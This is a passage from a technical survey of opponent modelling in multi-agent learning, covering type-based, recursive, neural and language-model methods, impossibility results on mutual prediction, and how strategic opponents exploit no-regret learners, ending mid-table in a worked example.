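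The data contradict this conclusion. A real reciprocator would have cooperated about 18 times out of 20, and the chance that it would cooperate 12 times or fewer is about 1 in 2,400. Applying Bayes' rule doesn't reveal the problem because it only compares the listed types with each other, and "defector" fits even worse.

A statistical test of the leading type alone, without comparing it to other types, would detect that it models the opponent poorly. Albrecht and Stone describe agents that run such tests and switch to another way of learning or a cautious default policy if the tests keep rejecting the model. An agent can also add a type that learns from the current opponent's moves. In one experiment that Albrecht and Stone cite, a type-based agent did well without the true types because its list included similar ones. However, no list is sure to contain a good match, and in some games two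 players provably cannot both predict each other correctly and play optimally on their predictions.

### Reasoning about the other agent's reasoning

An opponent may also be predicting the agent. Recursive methods therefore simulate the opponent's reasoning, including its reasoning about the agent. In the simplest version, level-$k$ reasoning, a level-0 player follows a fixed rule, such as choosing at random, and a level-$k$ player best-responds to players at level $k-1$.

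In the standard illustration, a guessing game, each player picks a number from 1 to 100, and whoever is closest to 80 per cent of the average wins. A level-1 player expects others to choose randomly, which gives an average of about 50, and so picks 40. A level-2 player expects others to pick 40 and picks 32, and a level-3 player picks about 26. Continuing this reasoning without limit leads to 1, the lowest number allowed, and everyone picking 1 is an equilibrium.

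Reasoning more levels deep is not always better. If the rest of the group picks 40, a player who reasons ten levels deep picks about 5 and loses. In 2004, Camerer and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to a large collection of games played by people and found that people reason about 1.5 levels deep on average. In experiments by de Weerd and colleagues with artificial players, levels beyond the second brought no significant benefit.

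The interactive POMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005, extends recursion to long interactions under uncertainty. In an ordinary POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), a single agent assigns probabilities to the parts of the state it cannot see. In the interactive version, the agent also assigns probabilities to different models of the other agent. Some of these models are simple rules. Others are themselves interactive POMDPs, containing probabilities for models of the first agent, and so on down to a fixed depth. To choose an action, the agent solves the problems at the bottom level first and uses the solutions as predictions at the level above. Albrecht and Stone point out that the bottom level treats the other agents as "noise" in the environment. The method therefore still relies, at that level, on the assumption that recursion was meant to replace.

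The computation required grows quickly with the depth of recursion. An agent that considers ten models at each of three levels has 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 decision problems to solve, each hard on its own. Nashed and Zilberstein (2022), in *A Survey on Opponent Modeling in Adversarial Domains*, judge that solving interactive POMDPs probably takes doubly exponential time even under simplifying assumptions. Most work on them uses approximations. Recursive methods also assume that the other agent is rational and reasons less deeply than the agent modelling it, so when two such agents model each other, at least one is wrong about how deeply the other reasons.

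*Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (2021) uses recursion against opponents that are still learning, because a model fitted to past play lags behind them. The system simulates how the opponent would respond to the agent's current policy, then to the agent's reply to that response, and so on. This produces several candidate opponent policies, which the system mixes according to how closely each matches the opponent's actual moves.

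### Neural models

All these methods need a person to specify the features, types or payoffs. Neural methods are designed to learn what matters about an opponent from the same experience that trains the policy. The system of He et al. (2016) was the first to do this with deep reinforcement learning, though its designers still chose the opponent network's inputs by hand.

One version of the system combines several "expert" networks. Each expert $i$ produces its own estimate $Q_i(s, a)$ of the value of an action, and the opponent network sets the weights $w_i$:

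$$Q(s, a) = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i(s, a)$$

As the learner observes more of the opponent, the weights shift towards the experts whose estimates suit the opponent's style of play. This resembles inference over types, except that training determines the types.

The earlier soccer results averaged over both kinds of opponent. When He and colleagues tested each kind separately, modelling helped only against the offensive opponent, where the version with experts averaged 0.870 and the plain learner 0.811. Against the defensive opponent, the plain learner scored 0.498, almost as well as a learner trained only against that opponent, and the version with experts scored slightly lower, at 0.486.

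Later systems did without the hand-made inputs. In *Agent Modeling as Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), for example, a network learns to predict the other agent's policy while learning its own.

*Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) introduces Self Other-Modeling, in which an agent uses its own policy to model another agent instead of building a second model. The policy network takes in the state, the agent's own goal and an estimate of the other agent's goal. To obtain the estimate, the agent runs the network from the other agent's position and adjusts the goal it feeds in until the output matches what the other agent did. The agent then uses the estimated goal to choose its own action.

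This method works if the other agent would behave as the modelling agent would in its place. An opponent with an unfamiliar style could easily cause it to infer the wrong goal. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) add that the method assumes a fixed, predefined set of goals, which many environments do not have.

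#### Inferring a hidden description

Often an agent cannot even see what the others are doing. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, address this with a pair of networks. The encoder reads only the agent's own observations $o$ and actions $a$, and compresses them into a short list of numbers, $z_t$. During training, the decoder has to reconstruct the other agent's observation and action from $z_t$:

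$$z_t = f(o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad g(z_t) \approx (o_t^{\text{other}}, a_t^{\text{other}})$$

The encoder must infer information about the other agent from the learning agent's own experience. The policy takes the encoder's output $z_t$ and the current observation as inputs. The decoder is used only during training, so at deployment the learning agent doesn't need access to the other agent's observations or actions.

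In experiments, this method improved returns significantly over agents with no model of others. Training requires the other agents' observations and actions, which in practice means using a simulator. The method also depends on the other agent's actions affecting what the modelling agent observes. Otherwise, the encoder learns an average over all the agents seen in training, which is little better than treating them as part of the environment.

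### Identifying an opponent in context

Sequence models, the type of neural network behind language models, can take the whole record of play as input. This lets them change their behaviour during an episode while their weights stay fixed, which is called in-context adaptation.

Jing and colleagues used this in their system, Transformer Against Opponents. They trained it on recorded games with many different opponents, so that it learned which responses suit which patterns of play. At deployment, it chooses its responses based partly on a window of the current opponent's recent behaviour. In theory, this is equivalent to Bayesian posterior sampling, in which the system draws an opponent at random according to the current probabilities and plays the best response to it. The system therefore resembles the type-based methods, with the training set in place of the list of types. It adapted to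 unfamiliar opponents faster than the alternatives did, but an opponent unlike any in the training set could presumably mislead it, just as Bayes' rule gives misleading results when the opponent's type is not on the list.

A later system by the same group also uses search. Its sequence model predicts the opponents' actions, and the agent uses these predictions to play out possible continuations before it moves. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues point out that this method, like several other neural methods, requires seeing the opponents' moves during play.

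*In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024) trains a single network to exploit many opponents without a separate prediction step. The network represents the current opponent only implicitly, in how it responds to the history. The paper describes this as simpler and more general than fitting an explicit model during play. It also acknowledges that how well the network can model an opponent depends largely on the length of the history, and that longer histories require larger models and more training. An opponent that knows how the agent adapts can also use this to extort it.

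### Language models that write down hypotheses

A language model can express a theory of an opponent in words. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), a language model reads the record of earlier negotiations and plays the opponent so that the agent can try out offers on it. This approach is close to fictitious play, and the simulated opponent likewise reflects only average past behaviour. The paper proves that the agent can nevertheless adapt to an opponent whose policy changes over time. When the simulation is uncertain how the opponent would respond, it leans towards responses that favour the agent, which could make a weak offer look better than it is.

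*Strategy-Augmented Planning for Large Language Models via Opponent Exploitation* (2025) places the opponent in a predefined space of strategies described by a few features. This representation is easy to inspect but, like a list of types, it cannot capture a strategy outside the predefined options.

The most elaborate of these methods is Structured Opponent Modeling, which Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SOM*, built around a structural causal model. This is a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects and a function gives each variable's value from the variables that point to it. The method works as follows:

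1. The graph starts with an arrow from each thing the agent can observe to the opponent's action.
2. After each round, the language model writes an explanation of why the opponent acted as it did.
3. It extracts intermediate steps from the explanation, such as a belief the opponent may have held, and adds them to the graph. Steps that keep recurring stay and the rest are deleted.
4. To predict the next action, the model works through the graph one variable at a time. For each variable, it consults similar examples of reasoning that led to correct predictions about the same opponent.
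5. The agent chooses its own action in the light of the prediction.

Cao and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o in three games, including the 80 per cent guessing game. There it won 53 per cent of the time on average across all opponents. A method that prompts the model to reason level by level won 45 per cent, and ordinary step-by-step reasoning 35 per cent. Adding the parts of the method one at a time gave these results:

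| Version | Prediction error (%) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 43.0 | 0.04 |
| With a fixed graph | 30.4 | 0.19 |
| With intermediate steps | 27.1 | 0.51 |
| With deletion of rare steps | 26.9 | 0.54 |
| With examples (full method) | 25.3 | 0.61 |

The intermediate steps reduced the error by only about three points, yet the win rate more than doubled. Prediction error is evidently a poor guide to how much a model will help. The gains from the last two additions are less certain because the final win rate has a margin of ±0.11.

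Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the graph shows dependencies inferred from observation, not verified causes of the opponent's behaviour. The language model proposes the explanations itself, and the stored examples may include wrong explanations that happened to predict correctly. Even so, loading a graph and examples built by GPT-4o into the much smaller Llama 3 8B raised its win rate against the same opponent from 0.07 to 0.31.

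#### Does the model track the opponent?

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested whether language models that play better also understand their opponents better. The game was hide-and-seek with the same payoffs as matching pennies. The opponents were programs, including some that reason recursively, so the experimenters knew exactly what each one "believed" and how likely it was to choose each action.

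Training the small model Qwen2.5-7B on good moves raised its score over 50 rounds against one recursive opponent from −13.5 to 2.3 as the seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as the hider. A second version, trained to state its reasoning as well as its move, also improved in both roles but did not learn to predict the opponent. When Xie and colleagues compared its predictions with the opponent's true probabilities, the mean squared error was 0.131, whereas answering "one half" every time would have given 0.052.

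Training the model directly on the opponent's probabilities worked only while the model also received a description of the opponent's type and settings. Its error was 0.012 with the description and 0.052 without it. Further training in which half the examples lacked the description reduced the error without it by about a third, compared with training that always included it. The gain varied between opponents, and predictions for the simplest one got worse.

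The larger GPT-5.4 also had trouble inferring its opponent's beliefs. It chose the best action in 66.7 per cent of decisions, which rose to 96.3 per cent when it was told the opponent's true beliefs. When it had to infer those beliefs from the history of play, its estimates were worse than answering "one half" every time, and asking it to report them did not reliably improve its predictions. Both tests were small, with 54 decisions in the first and 24 matches in the second, and newer models may do better.

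Having models write down hypotheses about their opponent had mixed effects on their play. When GPT-5.4 had to state the opponent's strategy, its predicted move and the best reply before acting, it scored about 9 points more per match as the hider but showed no clear gain as the seeker. With the same format, Qwen2.5-32B scored about 27 points lower as the seeker and 32 lower as the hider against a simple opponent that repeats a winning move and changes a losing one. Part of that drop may come from other differences between the runs, including an ambiguous instruction for the hider.

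If language models are better at using information about opponents than at inferring it, one option is to give them that information directly. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* has agents write their policies as programs and show each other the code. A language model reads the opponent's program, writes a program in response, then tests and revises it. This worked in several coordination games and a foraging task. The method only works among agents that are willing to disclose their code and can trust that the code they see is the code that runs.

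### When modelling pays

Researchers model opponents because they expect better predictions to lead to better play. Nashed and Zilberstein observe that this assumption is so universal that researchers rarely state it, and that many studies report a model's accuracy without measuring how much the agent gains from its predictions. Two studies from 2026 measured this gain directly.

#### Foraging in fog

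In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, a conference paper released in October 2026, Petran and Edelkamp (2027) had two agents race for food on an 11-by-11 grid. Each agent could see up to two squares away in "thick fog" and up to five in "thin fog". One map had seven pieces of food scattered behind walls, and the other had five close together in the middle. By symmetry, evenly matched agents should each collect half the food.

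One study compared a plain Q-learning agent with one that also had an opponent model. The model took the agent's recent observations as input and produced a map of where the opponent was probably heading. It was trained on completed games, where the opponent's actual destination was known. Both agents trained against a "greedy" opponent that heads for the nearest food, with three training runs per setting. They were then tested against this opponent and two others, one that picks food at random and a "tracker" that sees everything and tries to reach the food nearest the learner before the learner does.

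They also repeated the tests with the opponent model's map blanked out. The table shows how many more pieces of food per game the agent with the opponent model collected than the plain agent, on the map with scattered food and in the training setting where both agents learned reliably.

| Opponent | Fog | With the model's map | With the map blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Thick | +0.64 | −0.47 |
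| Greedy | Thin | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Random choice of food | Thick | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Random choice of food | Thin | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | Thick | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracker | Thin | +0.02 | −0.10 |

Against the greedy opponent, the agent with a model collected 95 to 99.9 per cent of its fair share, while the plain agent collected 77 to 88 per cent. Blanking the map of predictions removed this advantage in five of the six cases, so the agent was using the predictions. The drop somewhat overstates how much they helped, because the agent had never seen a blank map in training.

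There was no clear benefit against the tracker. Petran and Edelkamp explain that the tracker's goal is the learner itself, so predicting that goal gives the learner little it does not already know. The result for the random opponent in thick fog is also uncertain, because there were only three runs and the spread between them was as large as the average gain.

The benefit nearly disappeared on the map with closely packed food wherever the plain agent trained well. Losing one piece to the opponent matters little when another is next to it. A simpler aid could also replace most of the model. When both agents had a running estimate of where the food and the opponent were, the advantage against the greedy opponent fell from 0.96 to 0.04 in thin fog, and from 0.90 to 0.60 in thick fog. (These figures are averages over both training settings.)

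In the other training setting, where the agents learned from one step of reward instead of three, the plain agent often failed to learn properly, while the agent with a model never failed. This gave the agent with a model an advantage of 0.57 against the greedy opponent on the map with packed food in thick fog, and blanking the model's map only reduced the advantage to 0.53. The model had made training more stable, but the finished agent hardly used its predictions. Petran and Edelkamp cannot say whether the stability came from predicting the opponent's goals or from extra input based on past observations, which the plain agent lacked. A higher score for an agent with an opponent model is therefore not enough to show that it uses the model to anticipate its opponent.

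#### What to predict

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues asked which prediction is most useful. They compared an agent with no opponent model with three existing methods. The encoder-decoder of Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht predicts the opponent's current observation and next action, MeLIBA predicts the opponent's actions, and OMG predicts a future state of the game. They tested them in a three-card form of poker, a predator-prey chase, a foraging game and a football scenario with six opponents.

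No method was best in every game. The encoder-decoder did well at poker, where a hand is over in two or three moves, but struggled in games with more complicated rewards. OMG was among the best at foraging, but in the predator-prey game, where the agent could not see the whole state, it did worse than using no opponent model when the opponents were fairly similar. The differences between methods grew as the opponents became more varied, which makes sense, because there is little to gain from identifying an opponent if they all play alike.

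Their own method trains four encoders, which predict the opponents' actions, their observations, the future state and the agent's own future reward. A further network learns how much weight to give each one:

$$z = \sum_{k=1}^{4} w_k \odot e_k$$

Here $e_k$ is the output of encoder $k$, $w_k$ is a list of weights for its components, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists item by item. The policy takes the result, $z$, as input. This combination matched or beat the other methods in nearly every test, including most of those with unfamiliar opponents. When the policy used only one encoder at a time, each of the four did poorly in at least one game. Predicting the opponents' next actions, the most common choice in earlier work, generally did poorly but was highly competitive in football.

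The combined method also helped when the agent could see the whole state, since the players' positions do not reveal their policies. In the predator-prey game, two simpler versions with the same prediction tasks beat the agent with no model when the predators were partly hidden, but not when they were always visible. Some of what looks like opponent modelling may therefore be filling in missing information about the current state.

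The extra computation was modest. Choosing an action took 5.2 milliseconds instead of 1.8, and training took 4.3 hours instead of 3.2, compared with more than 25 hours for MeLIBA. In both this study and Petran and Edelkamp's, however, the opponents' policies did not change from game to game, and no opponent tried to mislead the agent's model.

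## Can a model of another learner be exactly right?

A model of a fixed opponent can keep improving as data comes in, but if the opponent is also modelling the learner, there may be no accurate model to converge on.

Suppose agent A predicts agent B by running a copy of B's program, and B predicts A in the same way. The copy of B starts a copy of A, which starts another copy of B, and so on, so neither agent ever produces a prediction. Practical recursive models avoid this by stopping at a fixed depth. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) points out that a cleverer method than simulation would not help. If some procedure could predict any program's output, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what was predicted.

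The same trick works against learners that predict from past play. In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1997) studied players who learn to predict each other while maximising their own payoffs. Nachbar notes in an earlier version of the paper that every prediction rule has an opponent that defeats it. This opponent shows heads whenever the rule gives heads a probability of 1/2 or less, and tails otherwise, so the forecast is wrong by at least 1/2 in every round. No learner can predict every possible opponent, so its accuracy depends on which opponents it meets.

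### A grain of truth

In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave a condition under which players learn to predict each other. Their players repeat a game for ever, know their own payoffs, see each other's moves and discount later rounds. Each player starts with probabilities for the strategies the others might be using, where a strategy is a policy for the whole repeated game. They update these probabilities by Bayes' rule and play a best response to them. If every player initially gives the others' actual strategies some positive probability, however small, their forecasts become accurate and play comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Kalai and Lehrer called this small probability a "grain of truth".

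A short calculation shows why a grain is enough. Let $w$ be the learner's initial probability for the opponent's true strategy. The learner's probability for any sequence of opponent moves is then at least $w$ times the true probability, which limits how wrong its forecasts can be in total. If the opponent shows heads in round $t$ with true probability $p_t$ and the learner forecasts $\hat{p}_t$, then

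$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2\,(\hat{p}_t - p_t)^2\right] \leq \ln \frac{1}{w}$$

If $w$ is one in a thousand, the right-hand side is about 6.9, so the forecast is off by 0.1 or more in at most about 345 rounds on average, however long the game lasts.

It is hard to find beliefs that meet the condition for all players at once. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small case where this is possible. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player expects the other to cooperate until some particular round, or until somebody defects, and then to defect forever. Whatever probabilities a player gives to the possible rounds, its best response is a strategy of the same kind, so each player's beliefs include the other's actual strategy. This fails if tit-for-tat is added to the strategies each player considers possible,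 because the best response is then outside that set.

### Why players who optimise are hard to predict

Nachbar showed that this is a general problem. The later and stronger version, Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, considers the set of strategies that each player anticipates from the other and shows that three reasonable requirements conflict:

- **Learnability:** if both players use anticipated strategies, their forecasts for the next round become accurate.
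- **Diversity:** the sets include simple variations. A player who anticipates a strategy also anticipates the same strategy with its actions relabelled, and for any strategy that randomises, a similar one that doesn't. The two players' sets are also built in the same way.
- **Consistency:** each player has a best response, at least approximately, among the strategies the other anticipates.

The conflict arises in any two-player game where neither player has an action that is always at least as good as the others, if the players care little enough about the future. In matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games, it arises no matter how patient the players are.

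Suppose the row player in matching pennies, who wins when the coins match, uses a strategy $s$ that never randomises. The column player could then win every round by using what Nachbar calls the "evil twin" of $s$, a strategy that always shows the opposite side to $s$. If the row player could learn to predict the twin, it would eventually see that $s$ was losing and abandon it. So $s$ can be a best response to the row player's beliefs only if those beliefs prevent it from learning to predict the twin. But the twin is $s$ with heads and tails swapped, so if the column player anticipates $s$, diversity requires the row player to anticipate the twin. Randomising does not avoid this problem, because a random strategy is a best response only if the fixed strategies it mixes are best responses too.

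Nachbar also gives an example in which each player expects the other to show heads every time, show tails every time, or toss a fair coin every time. One best response for the row player is to copy the column player's first move in every later round, and one for the column player is to show the opposite of the row player's first move in every later round. Neither strategy is among the three that the other player expects.

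Suppose both players show heads in the first round. The row player then sticks to heads and the column player switches to tails. After seeing heads and then tails, the row player rules out both constant strategies and becomes certain that its opponent is tossing a coin. Every move is equally good against a coin, so it has no reason to change. It loses every round from then on and treats the losses as bad luck. If the first moves differ, this happens to the column player instead.

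#### Dropping the assumptions about beliefs

Foster and Young reached a similar conclusion in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) without restricting the players' beliefs or how they learn. They start from a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium uses all the actions, such as matching pennies. They add a small random amount to each payoff, drawn once from a continuous range before play begins. Each player knows its own payoffs and how the random amounts were drawn, but not the other's payoffs. Players optimise exactly and learn only from observed moves. If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost every draw it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play does not come close to equilibrium.

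The argument is simplest for players who care only about the current round. A player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff. For a column player who forecasts heads with probability 0.127, this requires its four payoffs to satisfy one particular equation. Only finitely many histories can precede a given round, so the player can hold only finitely many forecasts. The chance that randomly drawn payoffs exactly satisfy any of the resulting equations is zero, so both players choose heads or tails without randomising in every round. If both forecasts were accurate, the player about to lose would predict the loss and switch, so at least one forecast must be wrong. Most of Foster and Young's proof extends this result to players who plan ahead.

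The argument relies on exact optimisation, so it does not apply to a player who randomises whenever two actions are nearly equally good, or to one with the noisy rationality that roboticists assume in people. By contrast, the 2005 version of Nachbar's result also covers players who optimise only approximately.

Nachbar's result requires players to learn to predict every strategy they anticipate. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) shows that they need only be able to learn optimal play, and that this weaker requirement can be met in many of the same games, including coordination games. Nachbar's result therefore shows that open-mindedness does not guarantee that learners will predict each other, not that they will fail to, because their expectations must already be partly compatible before play starts.

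### Agents that can predict their equals

Leike and colleagues instead looked for a large set of strategies that contains best responses to beliefs about that same set. Their solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it. A program can query the oracle about whether another program will output heads with probability greater than $p$. The oracle answers yes if the probability is higher than $p$ and no if it is lower. If it is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

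This exception resolves the paradox of the program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Suppose the program queries the oracle about whether it will show heads with probability greater than 1/2. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would show tails, and if it always answered no, the program would show heads, so either answer would be false. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program shows heads with probability exactly 1/2, which is the one case where a random answer is allowed. The program then plays the equilibrium strategy for matching pennies.

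The set consists of every strategy that a program can carry out using random numbers and the oracle. It includes all computable strategies and best responses to a wide range of beliefs about the set itself. To choose between two actions, an agent asks the oracle which is worth more. If they are worth the same, the oracle answers at random and the agent follows that answer.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found that the 2016 paper had not fully proved the result for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, and supplied a proof. They also explained why the earlier impossibility results do not apply. Some strategies in the set randomise in ways that no fixed strategy in the set can imitate, which violates part of Nachbar's diversity requirement. Foster and Young's argument fails because payoffs can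 no longer take arbitrary values from a continuous range, and because the oracle can make two actions exactly equal in value.

No program can compute a reflective oracle. The best available is "limit-computable", meaning a program can produce a series of answers that approaches the right one, but nobody can tell how close the current answer is. All the players must also share the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for people. The shared oracle seems to provide the prior agreement that Nachbar's players lacked. The result therefore proves that mutual prediction is consistent in principle, but it has little bearing on whether two independently built systems could achieve it.

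*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes embedded agents, which treat themselves as part of the world they predict. They forecast their own actions as well as their observations, so they can consider that another agent may run a similar algorithm. This allows forms of cooperation that agents cannot achieve if they treat their own choices as separate from the world.

In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, for example, an agent might assign probability $q$ to its partner running the same program and so making the same choice, and otherwise expect the partner's choice to be unrelated to its own. Cooperating then earns the agent 2 points more than defecting if the partner is a copy (3 instead of 1) and 1 point less if not, so cooperating is better on average whenever $q$ is above 1/3. An opponent that only appeared to be a copy could exploit this by defecting and collecting 4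 points.

In their idealised form, these agents can make consistent predictions about each other, however many levels of reasoning are involved. They start from a Solomonoff prior, which gives every possible program some weight and favours short ones. No program can compute this prior exactly, so these agents are also a theoretical standard that no one could build.

### Errors that better data can remove

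Many errors in opponent models are unrelated to these theorems. We can identify them by imagining that the opponent's policy is frozen. If the frozen policy also has limited memory, the regress disappears and the remaining errors have ordinary causes.

The simplest cause of error in a model of another agent is too few observations. If an opponent shows heads with a fixed probability, an estimate of that probability is typically off by about 0.05 after 100 rounds and 0.005 after 10,000. When some information is hidden, such as an opponent's cards in poker, reducing the error may require better access to that information as well as more data.

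A learner has to experiment to find out what would happen in situations it hasn't seen. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two agents play matching pennies without knowing the game. The first, which wins on a match, repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads. The second wins only a third of the rounds, although it could win half by tossing a coin, or all of them by repeating tails, tails, heads. It never tries either because it starts out almost certain that doing anything other than its routine would bring zero reward for ever. More rounds of the same play can't correct this belief, even though the agent's initial beliefs include a grain of truth.

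Bayesian posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling, avoids this trap because the agent keeps drawing new hypotheses and acting on each for a while. Agents that do this with access to a shared oracle come arbitrarily close to best responses in any computable game, even one they did not know at the start. However, they sometimes try moves a cautious agent would avoid, which matters if one mistake can do permanent harm.

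An attacker training against a frozen system faces only these ordinary limits.

### When a wrong model does no harm

A model can also be wrong without being exploited. If both players in matching pennies use fictitious play, each comes to model the other as tossing a fair coin, although typically neither is randomising. Yet neither loses on average. The same learner's model was also wrong against a rival that calculated the learner's next move, but that rival exploited the error and won all ten rounds.

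An error in the model lowers the learner's payoff only if it changes what the learner does. If an opponent shows heads 70 per cent of the time and the model predicts 90 per cent, the row player shows heads either way. A smaller error can do more harm: if the true figure is 55 per cent and the model predicts 45, the row player shows tails and averages −0.1 a round instead of 0.1.

To exploit an error that does affect play, an opponent has to find it and usually has to be able to bring about the situation it concerns. A mistake about what follows ten heads in a row is easy to reach, since the opponent can show heads ten times. A poker mistake that loses 10 chips but arises only with a hand dealt once in 10,000 loses an average of 0.001 chips a hand, because the opponent can't choose which cards are dealt. However, an error can sometimes be exploited even if the situation it concerns never occurs.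 The agent that always showed heads was wrong about what would happen if it changed its routine, and its opponent profited because the agent never changed it.

An agent may therefore not need a complete model. *fixed points in mortal population games* suggests infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which agents can hold partial models of each other. Such an agent predicts some features of the others' behaviour and prepares for the worst case in the remaining features. Some learners can limit their losses without predicting the opponent at all.

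## How much can a strategic opponent take from a learner that only counts payoffs?

Some learners have no opponent model and still come with a guarantee that holds against every opponent. They record what each of their actions has earned, or would have earned, and shift towards those with the highest totals. The guarantee limits their regret, which is how much more they would have earned by playing their best single action throughout:

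$$\text{Regret}(T) = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the learner's action in round $t$, and $u_t(a)$ is what action $a$ would have earned given the opponent's move in that round. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows, whatever the opponent does.

The best-known example is exponential weights, also called multiplicative weights or Hedge. Let $U(a)$ be the total that action $a$ would have earned so far, with payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The learner then plays $a$ with probability

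$$p(a) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)^{U(a)}}{\sum_{a'} (1+\varepsilon)^{U(a')}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a learning rate. Hartline shows that with $k$ actions and $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln k / T}$, the expected regret is at most $2\sqrt{\ln k / T}$ a round. For two actions, that is 0.053 over 1,000 rounds and 0.0053 over 100,000.

The rival that beat fictitious play in every round of matching pennies would gain very little from exponential weights tuned for 1,000 rounds. After the rival has shown tails once, this learner shows tails with a probability of only 0.506. Over the 1,000 rounds, the rival would win about 6.5 points on average, compared with 1,000 against fictitious play.

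A learner with low regret can still have a low payoff, because the regret formula holds the opponent's moves fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner's regret equals the number of times it cooperates, so a no-regret learner must end up defecting in nearly every round. It defects even against tit-for-tat, where steady cooperation would give it a far higher payoff but also the largest possible regret.

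### Learners that follow the totals

Exponential weights is a mean-based learner, a class that Braverman and colleagues defined in 2018. Mean-based learners favour whichever action has the highest total payoff so far. Over $T$ rounds, a learner is $\gamma$-mean-based if it plays an action with probability at most $\gamma$ whenever that action's total is more than $\gamma T$ behind another's, and it is mean-based if $\gamma$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows.

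With three actions and 1,000 rounds, exponential weights plays an action that is 100 rescaled points behind the leader about 4 per cent as often as the leader, and one that is 200 points behind 0.15 per cent as often. Two other common algorithms are also mean-based. Follow-the-perturbed-leader adds random amounts to the totals and plays the action with the highest result, and EXP3 receives only the payoff of the action it took.

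An opponent that knows the payoffs can work out these totals. Randomisation hides the learner's next move when the totals are close, but once one action is well ahead, the opponent can predict that the learner will choose it. The opponent can also change the totals through its own moves.

### What commitment is worth

The usual benchmark for what an opponent can gain is the Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn by committing first to a strategy, possibly a random mix, and letting the other player best-respond. In a zero-sum game, this is the value of the game. In a general-sum game, it is at least as high as the player's payoff in any Nash equilibrium, and often higher.

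Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, worked out when an opponent can beat this benchmark. The results below are for long games, where $V$ is the opponent's Stackelberg value.

| Situation | Opponent's average payoff per round |
|---|---|
| Any no-regret learner | Can get as close to $V$ as it likes |
| Constant-sum game | No more than $V$ |
| Learner has only two actions | No more than $V$ |
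| Learner has no swap regret | No more than $V$ |
| Mean-based learner with three or more actions | More than $V$ in some games |

To get close to $V$, the opponent plays its best commitment in every round, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is strictly the best one for the learner. Any other reply then costs the learner something, so a no-regret learner can choose it only in a vanishing share of rounds. (This assumes that the learner has no action that another action or mix always matches or beats.)

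In a constant-sum game, where the two payoffs always add up to the same amount, low regret fully protects the learner in the long run. The learner earns nearly as much as it would have earned from the best single reply to the opponent's average play, and the opponent gets only the rest.

The opponent can still collect gains that grow more slowly than the number of rounds, such as the 6.5 points in matching pennies. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) examines how an opponent that knows the learner's update rule can maximise this surplus. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, describe two sources of the surplus: the learner takes time to abandon bad actions, and it responds late when the opponent changes its play. A higher learning rate reduces the learner's loss from slow abandonment but increases its loss from late responses. With the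 usual rates, both losses grow roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the loss per round approaches zero.

### A thousand rounds against a learner with three actions

Deng and colleagues prove the result in the last line of the table with a single game. In the version below, a payoff of 0.1 replaces a small quantity that depends on the learner. The opponent chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

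| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent would most like to play Bottom against Right, but a learner that expects Bottom replies with Mid. If the opponent commits to playing Top with probability $p$, the learner's best reply is Mid when $p$ is below 1/2, Right when $p$ is between 1/2 and about 0.91, and Left when $p$ is higher. The opponent earns −2 against Mid, 0 against Left, and $2 - 4p$ against Right, which is at most 0 when Right is the learner's best reply. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

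Suppose the opponent plays Top 500 times and then Bottom 500 times against a learner that always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far.

| Rounds | Opponent plays | Learner plays | Opponent earns | Learner earns | Totals for Left, Mid and Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50 | 50, −500, 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −50 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | 0 | −450, 0, 0 |

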